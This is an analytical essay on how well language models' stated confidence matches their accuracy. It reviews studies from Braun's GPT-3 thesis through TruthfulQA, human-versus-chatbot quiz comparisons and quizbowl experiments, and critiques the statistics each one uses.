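A bachelor's thesis from the same year, Braun's *Verbal Epistemic Uncertainty Estimation for Numeric Values with GPT-3* (2022), provides clearer examples of confidence that was unrelated to accuracy. Braun collected 250 questions whose answers are whole numbers between 1 and 1999, such as the year Charlemagne became King of the Lombards (774). Braun then used six prompts to put these questions to four GPT-3 models that OpenAI had post-trained to follow instructions. OpenAI had not published the models'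 sizes, so the sizes in the table are estimates.

| Model | Parameters | Average accuracy | Worst and best prompt | Right with at least one prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 0.35 billion | 3% | 1% and 5% | 11% |
| Babbage | 1.3 billion | 12% | 4% and 22% | 28% |
| Curie | 6.7 billion | 30% | 9% and 42% | 51% |
| Davinci | 175 billion | 65% | 53% and 74% | 80% |

The plain question with no instructions worked best for every model. Curie and Davinci did worst with a prompt that introduced an inattentive contestant with very limited general knowledge. Davinci still got 53% right in that role, which Braun thought was better than most people would do.

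Larger models also made smaller errors. All four models' estimates were too low on average, and the bias was greater in the smaller models. The errors may be slightly understated, because when a reply contained several numbers, Braun's program used the one closest to the correct answer.

Braun then showed the models a proposed answer and asked in several ways whether it was right. The proposed number was either correct or too high by 10, 100 or 1,000.

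| Test | Davinci | Smaller models |
|---|---|---|
| "True" or "false" | Accepted over 80% of correct numbers and under 10% of those off by 1,000 | Curie and Babbage chose whichever option came last over 90% of the time; Ada chose "false" about 99% of the time |
| "True", "false" or "I don't know" | Accepted 75% of correct numbers and rejected 95% of those off by 1,000; chose "I don't know" 2.6% of the time | Chose "I don't know" 15% (Ada), 40% (Curie) and 68% (Babbage) of the time, but almost never "true" |
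| Choice of percentages | Nearly always 50% from one list; 60% or 80% from another | Curie nearly always chose 90% from one list and 60% from the other |
| Percentage in its own words | Mostly 50% or 100% for numbers that were correct or off by 10; mostly 0% or 10% for worse ones | Mostly above 90%, with little regard to the number |

The smaller models' frequent "I don't know" answers carried almost no information. Babbage and Ada gave this answer about equally often whatever number was proposed. Curie was more likely to choose "false" for numbers that were correct or nearly correct than for absurd ones. Davinci seldom answered "I don't know", but it did distinguish accurate numbers from inaccurate ones.

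Braun concludes that only Davinci was calibrated, and only in the two tests built around "true" and "false", with a weak sign of calibration in the free percentages. Braun uses the word loosely, to mean that Davinci accepted fewer proposals the further they were from the truth. That is discrimination, not calibration, because a plain "true" gives no probability to compare with accuracy. Davinci discriminated better when the wrong numbers were further off. With only two possible replies, AUROC is 0.5 plus half the difference between the acceptance rates for right and wrong proposals. Davinci accepted 70–75% of the numbers that were off by 10, so its AUROC for telling them from correct numbers was only about 0.54, compared with above 0.85 for numbers that were off by 1,000.

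Davinci's true-or-false judgements depended on the meaning of the question, unlike its percentages, which depended on which percentages were on offer. When Braun swapped the order of "true" and "false", Curie and Babbage reversed their verdicts, but Davinci said "true" only about 3 percentage points more often when it came last. Braun also rewrote 50 questions that Davinci had handled especially well. Paraphrasing them made almost no difference, and translating them into German or Spanish made Davinci's judgements moderately worse. Its judgement collapsed only when the text was hard for people to read too, such as when Braun removed all the vowels or put "42" between every two letters.

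Finally, Braun asked for ranges at eleven levels of confidence, from 0% to 100%. With the shortest prompt, Davinci's ranges contained the truth between 63% and 70% of the time at every level, so the requested percentage seemed to make little difference. Half of the ranges it gave with 100% confidence spanned one unit or less, but its range for the number of gold rings in "The Twelve Days of Christmas" ran from zero to 100 million.

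Ada, the smallest model, scored better than Davinci on calibration, but it often did so by copying an example from the prompt. With the longest prompt, its 80% ranges contained the truth exactly 80% of the time. Its average Brier score for confidence levels from 10% to 90% was 0.240, compared with 0.315 for Davinci and 0.183 for perfect calibration. The example, "50:2000", was there to show how to type a range. Most of the answers lay between those numbers, so Ada produced a good curve by copying the example more often at higher confidence levels. When Braun changed the example to "20:50", the share of Ada's ranges that contained the truth fell from 49% to 17%. A model with almost no relevant knowledge can therefore produce a good calibration curve.

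Even the smaller models may have had a signal that Braun's tests missed, because Braun recorded only each model's most probable reply. If Curie had given "false" a probability of 95% for correct numbers and 99% for wrong ones, it would have replied "false" every time, but the probabilities would have separated the two perfectly. Kadavath and colleagues found useful information in such probabilities from larger models.

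### Confidence in learned falsehoods

Some confident errors come from learning the training text well. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest version of GPT-3 gave a true but unhelpful answer, while the largest replied that you would have seven years of bad luck. *TruthfulQA* calls this an imitative falsehood, a false answer that is likely in the training text. It contrasts such answers with arithmetic errors, such as GPT-3 giving 1241 × 123 as 14,812 (the product is 152,643). People rarely write that mistake, so GPT-3 made it because it had not learned to multiply. Better learning should remove the arithmetic error, but it makes a model more likely to repeat a superstition.

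The benchmark has 817 questions about misconceptions, conspiracy theories, law, health and similar subjects. The most helpful prompt raised GPT-3's share of truthful answers from 20% to 58%, compared with 94% for a person with internet access. But the prompt mostly made GPT-3's answers less informative. The share that were both truthful and informative rose only from 18% to 21%.

When the researchers compared the probabilities of true and false answers, most models did worse than chance, so their confidence pointed the wrong way. Part of the reason is how the team chose the questions. They had dropped candidate questions that GPT-3 consistently got right, leaving 437, and then wrote 380 more without testing them on it. But several findings suggest that learned falsehoods were a large part of the problem:

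- GPT-Neo and GPT-J, a separate family of models trained on similar text, also became less truthful with size, although the team had not used them to select questions.
- Paraphrasing the questions changed the scores little.
- When the team changed one to three words to turn each question into ordinary trivia, larger models did better than smaller ones.

The last test is the most informative because it keeps the form of the question but removes the misconception. Given its result, odd phrasing probably didn't cause the errors.

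Post-training weakened the tendency of larger models to be less truthful. By early 2022, models that Anthropic and OpenAI had trained to be helpful and honest scored better, and at the largest sizes truthfulness rose with size again. Without that training, Anthropic's model still became less truthful as it got larger.

### Telling the explanations apart

Rescaling can repair the curve even of a model that has no signal, since Respondent B's curve was perfect too. A repaired curve is therefore not enough to show that the scale was wrong. After rescaling, a model with a usable signal still gives some answers much more confidence than others, and its AUROC is above 0.5.

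| Test | Doubt on the wrong scale | No signal of doubt | Learned falsehood |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | Above 0.5 | About 0.5 | Can be high on ordinary questions, but low where misconceptions are common |
| Rescaling | Repairs the curve and leaves confidences spread out | Repairs the curve by pulling all answers towards the average accuracy | Repairs the average but leaves the false answers too confident |
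| Similar question without the misconception | Still miscalibrated | Still no discrimination | Usually answered correctly |

Learned falsehoods are the hardest errors to detect from a calibration curve. Suppose a model answers 100 questions with 95% confidence. Eighty are ordinary, and it gets 76 of them right, so it is perfectly calibrated on those. The other 20 involve popular misconceptions, and it gets 2 right. Overall it is right 78% of the time, so it looks slightly overconfident across the board. Changing every 95% to 78% makes the curve perfect, but the model is now 17 points underconfident on the ordinary questions and still 68 points overconfident on the misconceptions. Agreement among repeated answers would not reveal the problem either. Somebody has to sort the questions by type, which requires already suspecting the misconception.

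An AUROC of 0.5 also applies only to the measure of confidence that was tested. In Lin and colleagues' study, the model's stated confidence was no better than a constant on multiplication and division, but the probabilities it assigned to the same answers were far more informative. Before concluding that a model has no signal about whether its answers are correct, researchers should check its token probabilities, its internal states and the agreement among its answers.

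The explanations can also overlap. A model may generally overstate its confidence, register no uncertainty about dates, and have learned a few myths. Its calibration curve would average the effects of all three.

### What one wrong answer cannot show

Calibration is measured over sets of answers, so it does little to explain why any particular answer is wrong. Hendrycks and colleagues looked through GPT-3's most confident mistakes and found that it had answered "23", with 97.5% confidence, when asked how many chromosomes human somatic (body) cells contain. The right answer is 46. This mistake alone is weak evidence of miscalibration, because even a perfectly calibrated model gets one in forty answers wrong at that confidence, and the researchers were looking for confident mistakes.

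Human cells have 23 pairs of chromosomes, and Hendrycks and colleagues noticed that many of GPT-3's other confident errors were also correct answers to slightly different questions. GPT-3 might have failed to distinguish chromosomes from pairs. Its training text might have used "23" near "human chromosomes" so often that it gave that number regardless of the question, or might have contained the same mistake. All three explanations would produce the same 97.5% confidence, and a model that was well calibrated overall could also produce it.

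Only further questions could separate these possibilities. One could ask GPT-3 how many pairs there are, reword the original question, or change the order of the options. If it answered 23 to both questions however they were worded, it would probably be relying on the association or on a learned error. If it switched to 46 when the question read "in total, counting each member of a pair", it would already have had the right fact. Braun's results make that plausible, since Curie answered 30% of the questions correctly with an average prompt but 51% with at least one of the six prompts.

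## Who is better calibrated when people and models answer the same questions?

Braun guessed in the thesis that GPT-3 knew more than most people, but tested no human participants. Psychologists have since given people and chatbots the same quizzes, and two of their papers reach nearly opposite conclusions, although their results differ less. In five studies, Cash and colleagues found that chatbots' confidence was about as accurate as people's, and perhaps slightly more so. Yoshizawa, Onzo and colleagues (2026), in *Metacognition of ChatGPT in confidence judgements*, found that people's confidence followed their accuracy closely, while GPT-4's stayed high almost regardless of its accuracy. The two papers used different questions, models and scores.

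### Five quizzes for people and chatbots

Cash and colleagues gave the same tasks to Americans recruited online and to the free versions of several chatbots. People and chatbots stated their confidence in each answer and estimated how many answers they would get right. The main measure, calibration error, is the absolute difference between the estimated and actual scores, averaged over participants or, for chatbots, over runs through the whole quiz.

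The football study covered ten weeks of the 2023–24 season. Each week, about 50 new people predicted the games. ChatGPT-3.5 and Bard, the forerunner of Gemini, predicted the same games once a week from a spreadsheet of earlier results. ChatGPT's estimate of its own score was about 67% almost every week and was off by 9 percentage points on average, compared with 16 for people's estimates. This is weak evidence because ChatGPT took part in only nine weeks and luck strongly affects such scores.

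On 9 March 2024, the day before the Oscars, 106 people picked winners in nine categories with five nominees each. They saw film summaries, review scores and box-office figures, and ChatGPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Ultra received the same information as text. Gemini got 6.13 picks right on average, and its average estimate of its score was also 6.13, though its estimates for individual runs were off by an average of 0.80. People got 3.65 right on average and estimated 4.29. ChatGPT was better than people at giving its right picks more confidence than its wrong ones, but Gemini was not.

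In the drawing game, 164 people guessed what 20 quick sketches showed. ChatGPT-4 did about as well, averaging 12.50 right compared with their 12.38. Gemini 1.5 Flash could barely do the task. On average, it predicted it would get 10.03 right, got 0.93 right, and afterwards estimated it had got 14.40 right. Yet when the psychologists pooled its answers, its AUROC was 0.74, close to people's 0.79, though the 0.74 is based on only about 28 right answers out of 600.

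The trivia questions were deliberately hard to look up. One was whether more or fewer than 75 of the 522 baseball players who hit at least one home run in 2024 hit exactly one. (The answer was 69.) The 110 participants got 11.52 of 22 questions right on average, barely better than chance, and their confidence did not distinguish right answers from wrong ones (pooled AUROC 0.50). Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 16.16 right and had the highest AUROC, at 0.65.

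The last study used facts about an unnamed university in the American Midwest that weren't available online. The questions included whether the women's basketball team had a higher average grade than the men's, and whether the most expensive jacket in the bookstore cost more than $125. On average, another 110 people got 15.45 of the 30 questions right and afterwards estimated that they had got 16.72 right. ChatGPT-4o averaged 16.30 correct answers and estimated 22.92.

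Scores, estimates and calibration errors in the table are percentages of the questions in each quiz. Where an arrow joins two figures, the first is from before the main task and the second is from after it. In the first two studies, an overall estimate was collected only once, after the predictions.

| Quiz | Judge (people or runs) | Right | Estimated | Calibration error | AUROC, pooled | AUROC, averaged over individuals |
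|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Football | People (502) | 61 | 59 | 16 | 0.52 | 0.62 |
| | ChatGPT-3.5 (9) | 66 | 67 | 9 | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| | Bard (10) | 57 | 66 | 11 | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| Oscars | People (106) | 41 | 48 | 18 | 0.58 | 0.68 |
| | ChatGPT-3.5 (15) | 58 | 65 | 14 | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| | Gemini 1.0 Ultra (15) | 68 | 68 | 9 | 0.58 | 0.63 |
| Drawing | People (164) | 62 | 66 → 64 | 15 → 12 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
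| | ChatGPT-4 (30) | 63 | 66 → 80 | 7 → 18 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| | Gemini 1.5 Flash (30) | 5 | 50 → 72 | 46 → 67 | 0.74 | 0.83 |
| Trivia | People (110) | 52 | 51 → 44 | 16 → 17 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| | ChatGPT-4o (100) | 63 | 78 → 78 | 15 → 16 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| | Gemini 1.5 Flash (100) | 45 | 67 → 75 | 22 → 30 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (100) | 73 | 64 → 68 | 10 → 7 | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| | Claude 3.5 Haiku (100) | 60 | 67 → 62 | 11 → 9 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
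| University | People (110) | 52 | 60 → 56 | 16 → 14 | 0.52 | 0.57 |
| | ChatGPT-4o (100) | 54 | 76 → 76 | 21 → 22 | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| | Gemini 2.0 Flash (100) | 56 | 59 → 67 | 5 → 12 | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (100) | 64 | 63 → 68 | 4 → 5 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| | Claude 3.5 Haiku (100) | 47 | 60 → 58 | 13 → 12 | 0.54 | 0.53 |

The chatbots had a smaller calibration error than people in 13 of 24 comparisons, a similar one in 4 and a larger one in 7, with estimates made before and after a task counted separately. The two Claude models did better than people in all 8 of their comparisons. ChatGPT and Gemini together did better in 5 and worse in 7, so the chatbots' overall lead comes from Claude.

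The result for discrimination depends on how the psychologists computed it. When they pooled everyone's answers, the chatbots beat people in 6 of 14 comparisons and never did worse. When they computed a separate AUROC for each participant, the chatbots did better 4 times and worse 4 times. Pooling lowers people's scores because people differ in how they use the confidence scale, whereas repeated runs of one model use it more uniformly. The per-participant figures are noisier but fairer, and they show that neither group did better overall.

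### Estimates before and after the task

In the last three studies, people and chatbots estimated their score after a short practice round with feedback, and again at the end. People's calibration error in the drawing game fell from 2.95 sketches to 2.36. It also fell in the university quiz, from 4.84 questions to 4.28, though that drop could be chance. Gemini's error grew in all three studies. ChatGPT's error more than doubled in the drawing game, from 1.47 to 3.67, because it raised its estimate from 13.23 to 16.07.

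Cash and colleagues attribute this contrast to feelings of ease and difficulty, which they think chatbots lack. Daniel Oppenheimer, one of the psychologists, says in Carnegie Mellon University's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident* that AI "appears not to engage in introspection, at least not skillfully".

Haiku's error fell in both quizzes it took, while Sonnet's fell in one and rose in the other. Taking the trivia quiz made people too pessimistic. Their average estimate fell from 11.15 to 9.69, although they could have expected to score 11 by tossing a coin. In the drawing game, people's estimates improved mostly because individuals moved closer to their own scores, since the average estimate fell only from 13.10 to 12.87. On an earlier poster about the first three studies, Cash and colleagues reported that this drop in overconfidence was not statistically significant.

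Newer models also struggle to predict their own success. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) reports that newer and larger models were generally no better at estimating how likely they were to solve coding tasks before trying them, although Claude models had improved. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026), ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra substantially overestimated how well it would do on 100 mathematical conjectures, but its confidence was useful for picking out the promising ones. Neither study had a human group.

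### GPT-4 and 87 people on questions about Japan

Yoshizawa and colleagues took 20 facts about Japan and asked about each in three ways. One open question was "What is the largest lake in Japan?" Its two-choice version asked whether Lake Biwa was the largest, and its four-choice version listed four lakes. The participants, who answered in 2023, were 87 Japanese speakers recruited through two of the researchers' X accounts. GPT-4, by then an old model, answered the same questions 87 times in December 2025.

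| Format | Judge | Right | Confidence | Confidence when right | Confidence when wrong | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two choices | People | 73% | 72% | 78% | 57% | 0.70 |
| | GPT-4 | 87% | 95% | 96% | 91% | 0.73 |
| Four choices | People | 73% | 70% | 77% | 51% | 0.76 |
| | GPT-4 | 88% | 97% | 96% | 99% | 0.40 |
| Open | People | 52% | 56% | 74% | 36% | 0.81 |
| | GPT-4 | 78% | 93% | 96% | 85% | 0.78 |

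As a group, people were within four points of perfect calibration in every format. GPT-4 was overconfident by 8, 9 and 15 points. When the questions became harder, people lowered their confidence by about as much as their accuracy fell, but GPT-4 lowered its confidence much less.

The discrimination results are more mixed. GPT-4's AUROC differed significantly from people's only on the four-choice questions, where GPT-4 was more confident in its wrong answers than in its right ones. Yoshizawa and colleagues also measured how much knowing whether confidence was high or low reduces uncertainty about whether an answer was right. On this measure, which adjusts for accuracy, knowing people's confidence removed 21%, 27% and 37% of the uncertainty in the three formats, and knowing GPT-4's removed 27%, 9% and 29%, so GPT-4 did better only with two choices. The researchers set the boundary between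 high and low confidence separately for each participant to make the result as favourable as possible, so these percentages are all probably somewhat too high.

### Does GPT-4 monitor its own uncertainty?

Yoshizawa and colleagues infer that GPT-4's confidence reflects the structure of its outputs and not genuine monitoring of its own uncertainty. They cite GPT-4's narrow range of confidence, its poor results on the four-choice questions, and a comparison across the 60 questions, in which the correlation between average confidence and the share of right answers was 0.83 for people and 0.33 for GPT-4.

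The narrow range is weak evidence, because confidence on the wrong scale can still separate right answers from wrong ones. GPT-4's confidence did so on the open questions, with an AUROC of 0.78 compared with 0.81 for people, and that difference could be due to chance.

The four-choice result depends on very few errors. GPT-4 got 88% of 20 questions right, so it made two or three mistakes per run. If each answer had an independent 88% chance of being right, its score would typically vary by about 7 points between runs, but it varied by only 3. This suggests that GPT-4 mostly got the same few questions wrong every time. Two or three learned falsehoods could explain an AUROC of 0.40, and repeating the quiz 87 times would not show whether the pattern holds for other questions.

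The correlations are also hard to compare because they average over different things. Averaging over 87 people removes most of the noise in any one person's confidence and leaves a shared sense of which questions are hard, while averaging over 87 runs of GPT-4 gives the view of a single model. The 0.83 for people therefore describes a crowd, and a typical person's correlation would be lower. When calculated across participants and runs instead, the correlations between average confidence and accuracy were similar, at 0.53 for people and 0.57 for GPT-4.

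Yoshizawa and colleagues analysed only stated confidence. *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models* (2025) reports that token probabilities usually separate right answers from wrong ones better than stated confidence does. Yoshizawa and colleagues warn that their results may reflect poor calibration rather than a lack of self-monitoring, and that training on human preferences may have caused the models' overconfidence.

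Conversely, useful confidence does not prove self-monitoring, because it could reflect how hard each question is for everyone. One test is whether a model's confidence predicts its own success better than it predicts other models' success. *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (2026) found that a model's estimates of difficulty predicted other models' performance about as well as its own. Kadavath and colleagues had found that models predicted their own success slightly better, but only after training them to make such predictions. So the inference about GPT-4 may well be right, but the quiz about Japan does not establish it. The same test would be informative for the 87 people, whose confidence may also depend a good deal on a general sense of difficulty.

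### Why the two papers disagree

The papers mostly agree that OpenAI's models are overconfident. ChatGPT-4o overestimated its score by 15 points on the trivia and 22 on the university quiz, and GPT-4 was overconfident by 8 to 15 points on the questions about Japan. Cash and colleagues judge chatbots more favorably, partly because they also tested Claude. Another reason is that they rely on calibration error, which counts every individual's mistake, whereas people look best in group averages.

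People's discrimination differed more between the two sets of questions than the models' did. The average person's AUROC was 0.55 on the American trivia and between 0.70 and 0.81 on the questions about Japan. Someone who is asked for Japan's largest lake either remembers a name or doesn't, and the feeling of remembering is a good guide to whether the answer is right. Hardly anyone remembers how many baseball players hit exactly one home run. People guessed on nearly all of the American questions, so an AUROC near 0.5 was almost inevitable, however well they could judge their own knowledge.

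Claude Sonnet got 73% of the same trivia right, so it had some knowledge on which to base its confidence. The gap in AUROC between Sonnet and people may come mostly from the difference in how much they knew. *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026) recommends measures that adjust for such differences, such as meta-d′. Meta-d′ measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, in the same units as d′, the standard measure of task performance. Dividing meta-d′ by d′ shows how efficiently a judge's confidence uses the information behind the answers. Cash and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy affects AUROC but don't report an adjusted score.

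The order of the questions could also have helped the people in Japan. They answered the open questions first, then the two-choice ones and finally the four-choice ones, so by the end they had already seen Lake Biwa proposed as the answer. GPT-4 answered each question with no memory of the others.

### Why a hundred runs are not a hundred people

Both papers compare a group of people with a set of runs, treating each run as another participant. But runs of one model are more like one person retaking the same quiz with no memory of the previous attempts. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) repeated a quiz five times with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o in *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias*, and fewer than 2% of the answers changed each time.

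Asking a model the same questions repeatedly makes the statistics look more certain than they are. Sonnet's trivia AUROC of 0.65 seems to come from 2,200 answers. If all 100 runs had given the same answers, it would come from only 22, about 16 right and 6 wrong, and chance would typically move it by about 0.13. The true uncertainty lies between these extremes, because Sonnet's answers did vary somewhat. Cash and colleagues recognise the problem and note that a higher temperature setting would make the runs more varied. Even then, the runs would not be different individuals. Researchers need more questions to learn about one model, and more models to learn about models in general.

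Luck also affects people's and models' results differently. Among 110 people, some are lucky and some unlucky, and calibration error averages over both. A model's runs tend to be lucky or unlucky together. On the university quiz, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's estimates of its score were off by only 1.50 questions on average. But if its chance of a right answer was 64% on every question, a new set of 30 would typically change its score by two or three, so its small error may be partly due to a favourable set of questions.

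Calibration error also reveals less about self-knowledge than it seems to. Someone who knew only that the university quiz was hard could repeat respondent B's trick by tossing a coin for all 30 questions and estimating 15 right answers. That estimate would be off by 2.2 on average. Estimating afterwards, people were off by 4.28, ChatGPT by 6.62, Haiku by 3.64 and Gemini by 3.58. Only Sonnet did better than the coin-tosser.

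People's errors were large mainly because their estimates varied so much. On the university quiz, the average person overestimated by only 1.27 questions, but some people were far too high and others far too low. The published averages and spreads imply a correlation of about 0.35 between people's estimated and actual scores in the drawing game, and of roughly zero in the trivia quiz. People as a group had a fair idea of how hard the trivia was, but individuals could not tell whether they had done better or worse than others. Average overconfidence is the better guide to whether people are biased, but individual error is more useful for judging how far to trust one particular person.

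The choice of which people and models to compare may also favour the models. Cash and colleagues point out that they compared ordinary people with the best models on the market, because companies don't release poor ones. But they used free versions, starting with ChatGPT-3.5, and paying users already had access to better ones.

### Judges who know about equally much

The hard-easy effect makes it risky to compare the calibration of judges whose accuracy differs. Because GPT-4 was more accurate than people in the Japanese study, the effect should have made it less overconfident than they were. It was more overconfident, so the difference in accuracy cannot explain the result.

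Sun and colleagues compared people and models with similar accuracy. A program used logical rules to combine facts from Wikidata, an online database, into yes-or-no questions that the models were unlikely to have seen. Five models answered 10,000 of these questions, and people recruited online each answered ten from a subset of 2,000. The questions call for some reasoning, so they test more than intuition.

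The next table lists every model whose accuracy was within five percentage points of people's in the two sets of experiments. Overconfidence is in percentage points. For the studies by Cash and colleagues, it is based on the estimate given after the task.

| Quiz and model | Model right | People right | Model's overconfidence | People's overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Football, Bard | 57% | 61% | 9 | −2 |
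| Drawing, ChatGPT-4 | 63% | 62% | 18 | 2 |
| University, ChatGPT-4o | 54% | 52% | 22 | 4 |
| University, Gemini 2.0 Flash | 56% | 52% | 12 | 4 |
| University, Claude 3.5 Haiku | 47% | 52% | 11 | 4 |
| Reasoning, GPT-4o | 63% | 66% | 30 | 4 |
| Reasoning, Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) | 63% | 66% | 23 | 4 |
| Reasoning, Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters) | 61% | 66% | 33 | 4 |

People were less biased in all eight comparisons. This is their clearest advantage in these experiments, but it is smaller for estimates made before the task. In those estimates, ChatGPT and people overestimated their drawing game scores by the same amount, and Gemini was closer to its real score on the university quiz than people were to theirs. The table omits Claude Sonnet because it was always more accurate than people. It underestimated its trivia score by 5 points and overestimated its university score by 3,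 so its bias was about as small as people's.

In the study by Sun and colleagues, people and models were similarly overconfident when they claimed to be certain. People were right 81% of the time when they were 100% sure, and the corresponding estimates were 80% for GPT-4o and 86% for the reasoning model o1. People and GPT-4o differed at lower confidence, where a 10-point drop in confidence came with a drop in accuracy of about 5 points for people and about 26 points for GPT-4o.

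Sun and colleagues interpret the steep slope as a strong Dunning-Kruger effect, the tendency of those who know least to overestimate themselves most. It could also mean that GPT-4o states its confidence within too narrow a range. If a perfectly calibrated judge compressed confidences of 50% to 100% into the range from 80% to 100%, accuracy would fall 25 points for every 10-point drop in stated confidence, even though the judge would know just as much about their own errors as before.

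The test was also unusually hard for some models. GPT-3.5 got only 35% of the questions right, below the 50% expected from random guessing, yet its average confidence was 94%. It must have made systematic mistakes on these questions, so its overconfidence of 59 percentage points may not be typical of other tasks.

### Newer models

The newest comparisons use much better models but have weaker data on people. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gave 200 multiple-choice questions to 15 models and one human volunteer. The questions covered mathematics, spatial puzzles, the exact wording of well-known books, and facts that hardly anyone could know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. The volunteer had internet access and one minute per question.

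Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best Brier scores, both 0.103. The volunteer scored 0.105, a difference too small to be meaningful with 200 questions. The volunteer had the best ECE, at 0.053, compared with 0.069 for Opus and 0.086 for Gemini. The models still did as well on the Brier score because it also rewards accuracy, and they were more accurate. The last two columns of the table compare each judge with a respondent B who has the same accuracy and always states that accuracy as their confidence.

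| Judge | Accuracy | Brier score | Respondent B's Brier score | Improvement over B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteer | 70.5% | 0.105 | 0.208 | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.182 | 44% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.143 | 28% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.247 | 48% worse |

By this measure, the volunteer made the best use of confidence, and Gemini's good Brier score came largely from knowing more. But one volunteer cannot represent people in general. Someone who can search the web also usually knows whether the search succeeded, which is a much better cue than intuition. The volunteer's figures are also slightly inconsistent, because the accuracies ffrench-Constant and colleagues give for the four equally large groups of questions average 66%, not 70.5%.

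*Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared 19 models with far more people, the 1,667 adults who had judged the same images in an earlier study. The task was to say whether each portrait was a real photograph or AI-generated. People got 85% right overall. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July 2026, got 92.8% right, clearly better than people in their twenties, who averaged 88.5%.

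The models' calibration improved quickly. Most of the 14 models tested in June 2026 were overconfident, by up to 29 points. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol's average confidence was within 0.1 points of its accuracy, and Claude Fable 5 was underconfident by 5.7 points. Both were also more confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones, GPT-5.6 Sol by 8.5 points and Claude Fable 5 by 9.3.

This doesn't settle whether the models are better calibrated than people, because people rated their confidence only in a survey after the session, not for each portrait. More confident people tended to be more accurate, with a correlation of 0.379, but that doesn't show whether anyone was more confident when right than when wrong. The paper's full title adds that the models have not overtaken people's "calibration", but the word there means the balance between calling images real and calling them fake. People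 were almost perfectly balanced, whereas Claude Fable 5 called 23% of the real photographs AI-generated.

GPT-5.6 Sol was well calibrated on portraits but overconfident on another test. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) asked models to answer questions as agents, and Sol stated about 98% confidence but got about 82% right. Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated on the standard version and mildly overconfident when the evidence was buried.

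Discrimination can vary as much within a single benchmark. *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (2026) gave 1,500 multiple-choice questions to 33 models. One model had an AUROC of 0.71 overall, but 0.89 on applied subjects and 0.49, about chance, on natural science. If people's AUROC were 0.70 in both areas, that model's discrimination would be much better than theirs on applied subjects and much worse on natural science.

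## Who knows better when to trust an answer?

Players of quizbowl, an academic trivia contest, constantly have to act on their confidence, while people who state a percentage in an experiment rarely do. A moderator reads clues that get steadily easier, and any player may interrupt with an answer. A right answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 5, so a good player needs to sense when a guess has become safe enough. *GRACE* (Sung, Fleisig and colleagues, 2025) used this game to compare people with language models.

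### Interrupting the question

Expert writers wrote 243 questions, most with about five sentences of clues to a single answer. One question, whose answer is the haka, starts with a clue about a dance that Spanish and Dutch footballers seemed to perform in training at the 2023 Women's World Cup. It ends by asking for the Māori ceremonial dance seen in recent protests in New Zealand.

Seventeen teams of experienced players took part in 93 matches, 55 of them against GPT-4, GPT-4o or a small model from Mistral. The players pressed a buzzer to interrupt a question. The researchers worked out in advance when each model would interrupt. They fed it each question about 13 words at a time and recorded its best guess at every step. The model interrupted as soon as the probability of its written answer passed a threshold, about 97% for the GPT models and 95% for Mistral's. The researchers had set these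 thresholds, using questions from a 2023 contest, to give a model the best chance of answering correctly before an average player did.

To measure knowledge separately from timing, the team also asked fifteen players to write down a guess after every clue and say whether they would have interrupted. For most of a question, GPT-4 and GPT-4o were more accurate than the bottom three-quarters of these players. But in the matches, the models tended to interrupt with wrong answers more often than people did and with right answers less often. One player said the models knew a lot but were "quite bad at gauging how well they knew something". Sung and colleagues conclude that people were less accurate than the models but generally better calibrated.

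### Is good timing the same as good calibration?

The best moment to interrupt depends on the opponent as well as on confidence, as *Quizbowl* (2019) explains. Suppose the other team is certain to answer correctly at the next clue. Waiting then leaves you 10 points behind. Interrupting puts you 10 points ahead if your guess is right and 15 behind if it is wrong, because the other team collects its 10 points as well. If your guess has a chance p of being right, you should interrupt when

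10p − 15(1 − p) > −10

which means whenever p is above 20%. But if the other team will never find the answer, and you are sure to recognise it from the later clues, you should wait until you are certain. A team that is often wrong when it interrupts may therefore be well calibrated and playing sensibly. Nobody recorded the players' confidence as a number, so there is no human ECE or Brier score to set beside the models'.

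Another problem is that the models' thresholds stayed fixed, so a threshold that worked on the 2023 questions could be too low for harder ones. Players, however, could become more cautious after a few bad interruptions.

The survey of fifteen players avoids this difficulty. The players were usually more than 50% likely to answer when their guess was right, compared with less than 45% for the models, and they were typically less likely than the models to answer when it was wrong. Boldness alone can't explain this, because it would have made the players answer more often in both cases. No other threshold would have let the models match the players, because a stricter one would have cut their right answers along with their wrong ones. The players were therefore better at telling their right guesses from their wrong ones, which is discrimination rather than calibration.

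The matches used token probabilities, but the models might have done better with stated confidence. For both GPT models, stated confidence had a better Brier score on these questions (about 0.27) than token probabilities did (0.38 for GPT-4 and 0.34 for GPT-4o). Even 0.27 is worse than the 0.25 that a model would get by saying 50% every time, so the GPT models judged their answers badly here with either signal.

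The choice of questions is a more serious objection. While writing, the question writers could see GPT-3.5's guess and confidence after each sentence. They were told to keep its guess wrong until at least the next-to-last sentence, and confident wrong guesses were welcome. They also had to make sure that most people could answer by the end. GPT-4 and GPT-4o come from the same company as GPT-3.5 and probably share some of its mistakes. After 60% of the clues, GPT-4 got 31% of these questions right, compared with 80% on an older set that was also designed to be hard for computers. As with Humanity's Last Exam, choosing questions that models get wrong exaggerates their overconfidence. An equally unfair test for people would use questions on which experienced players tend to interrupt too soon.

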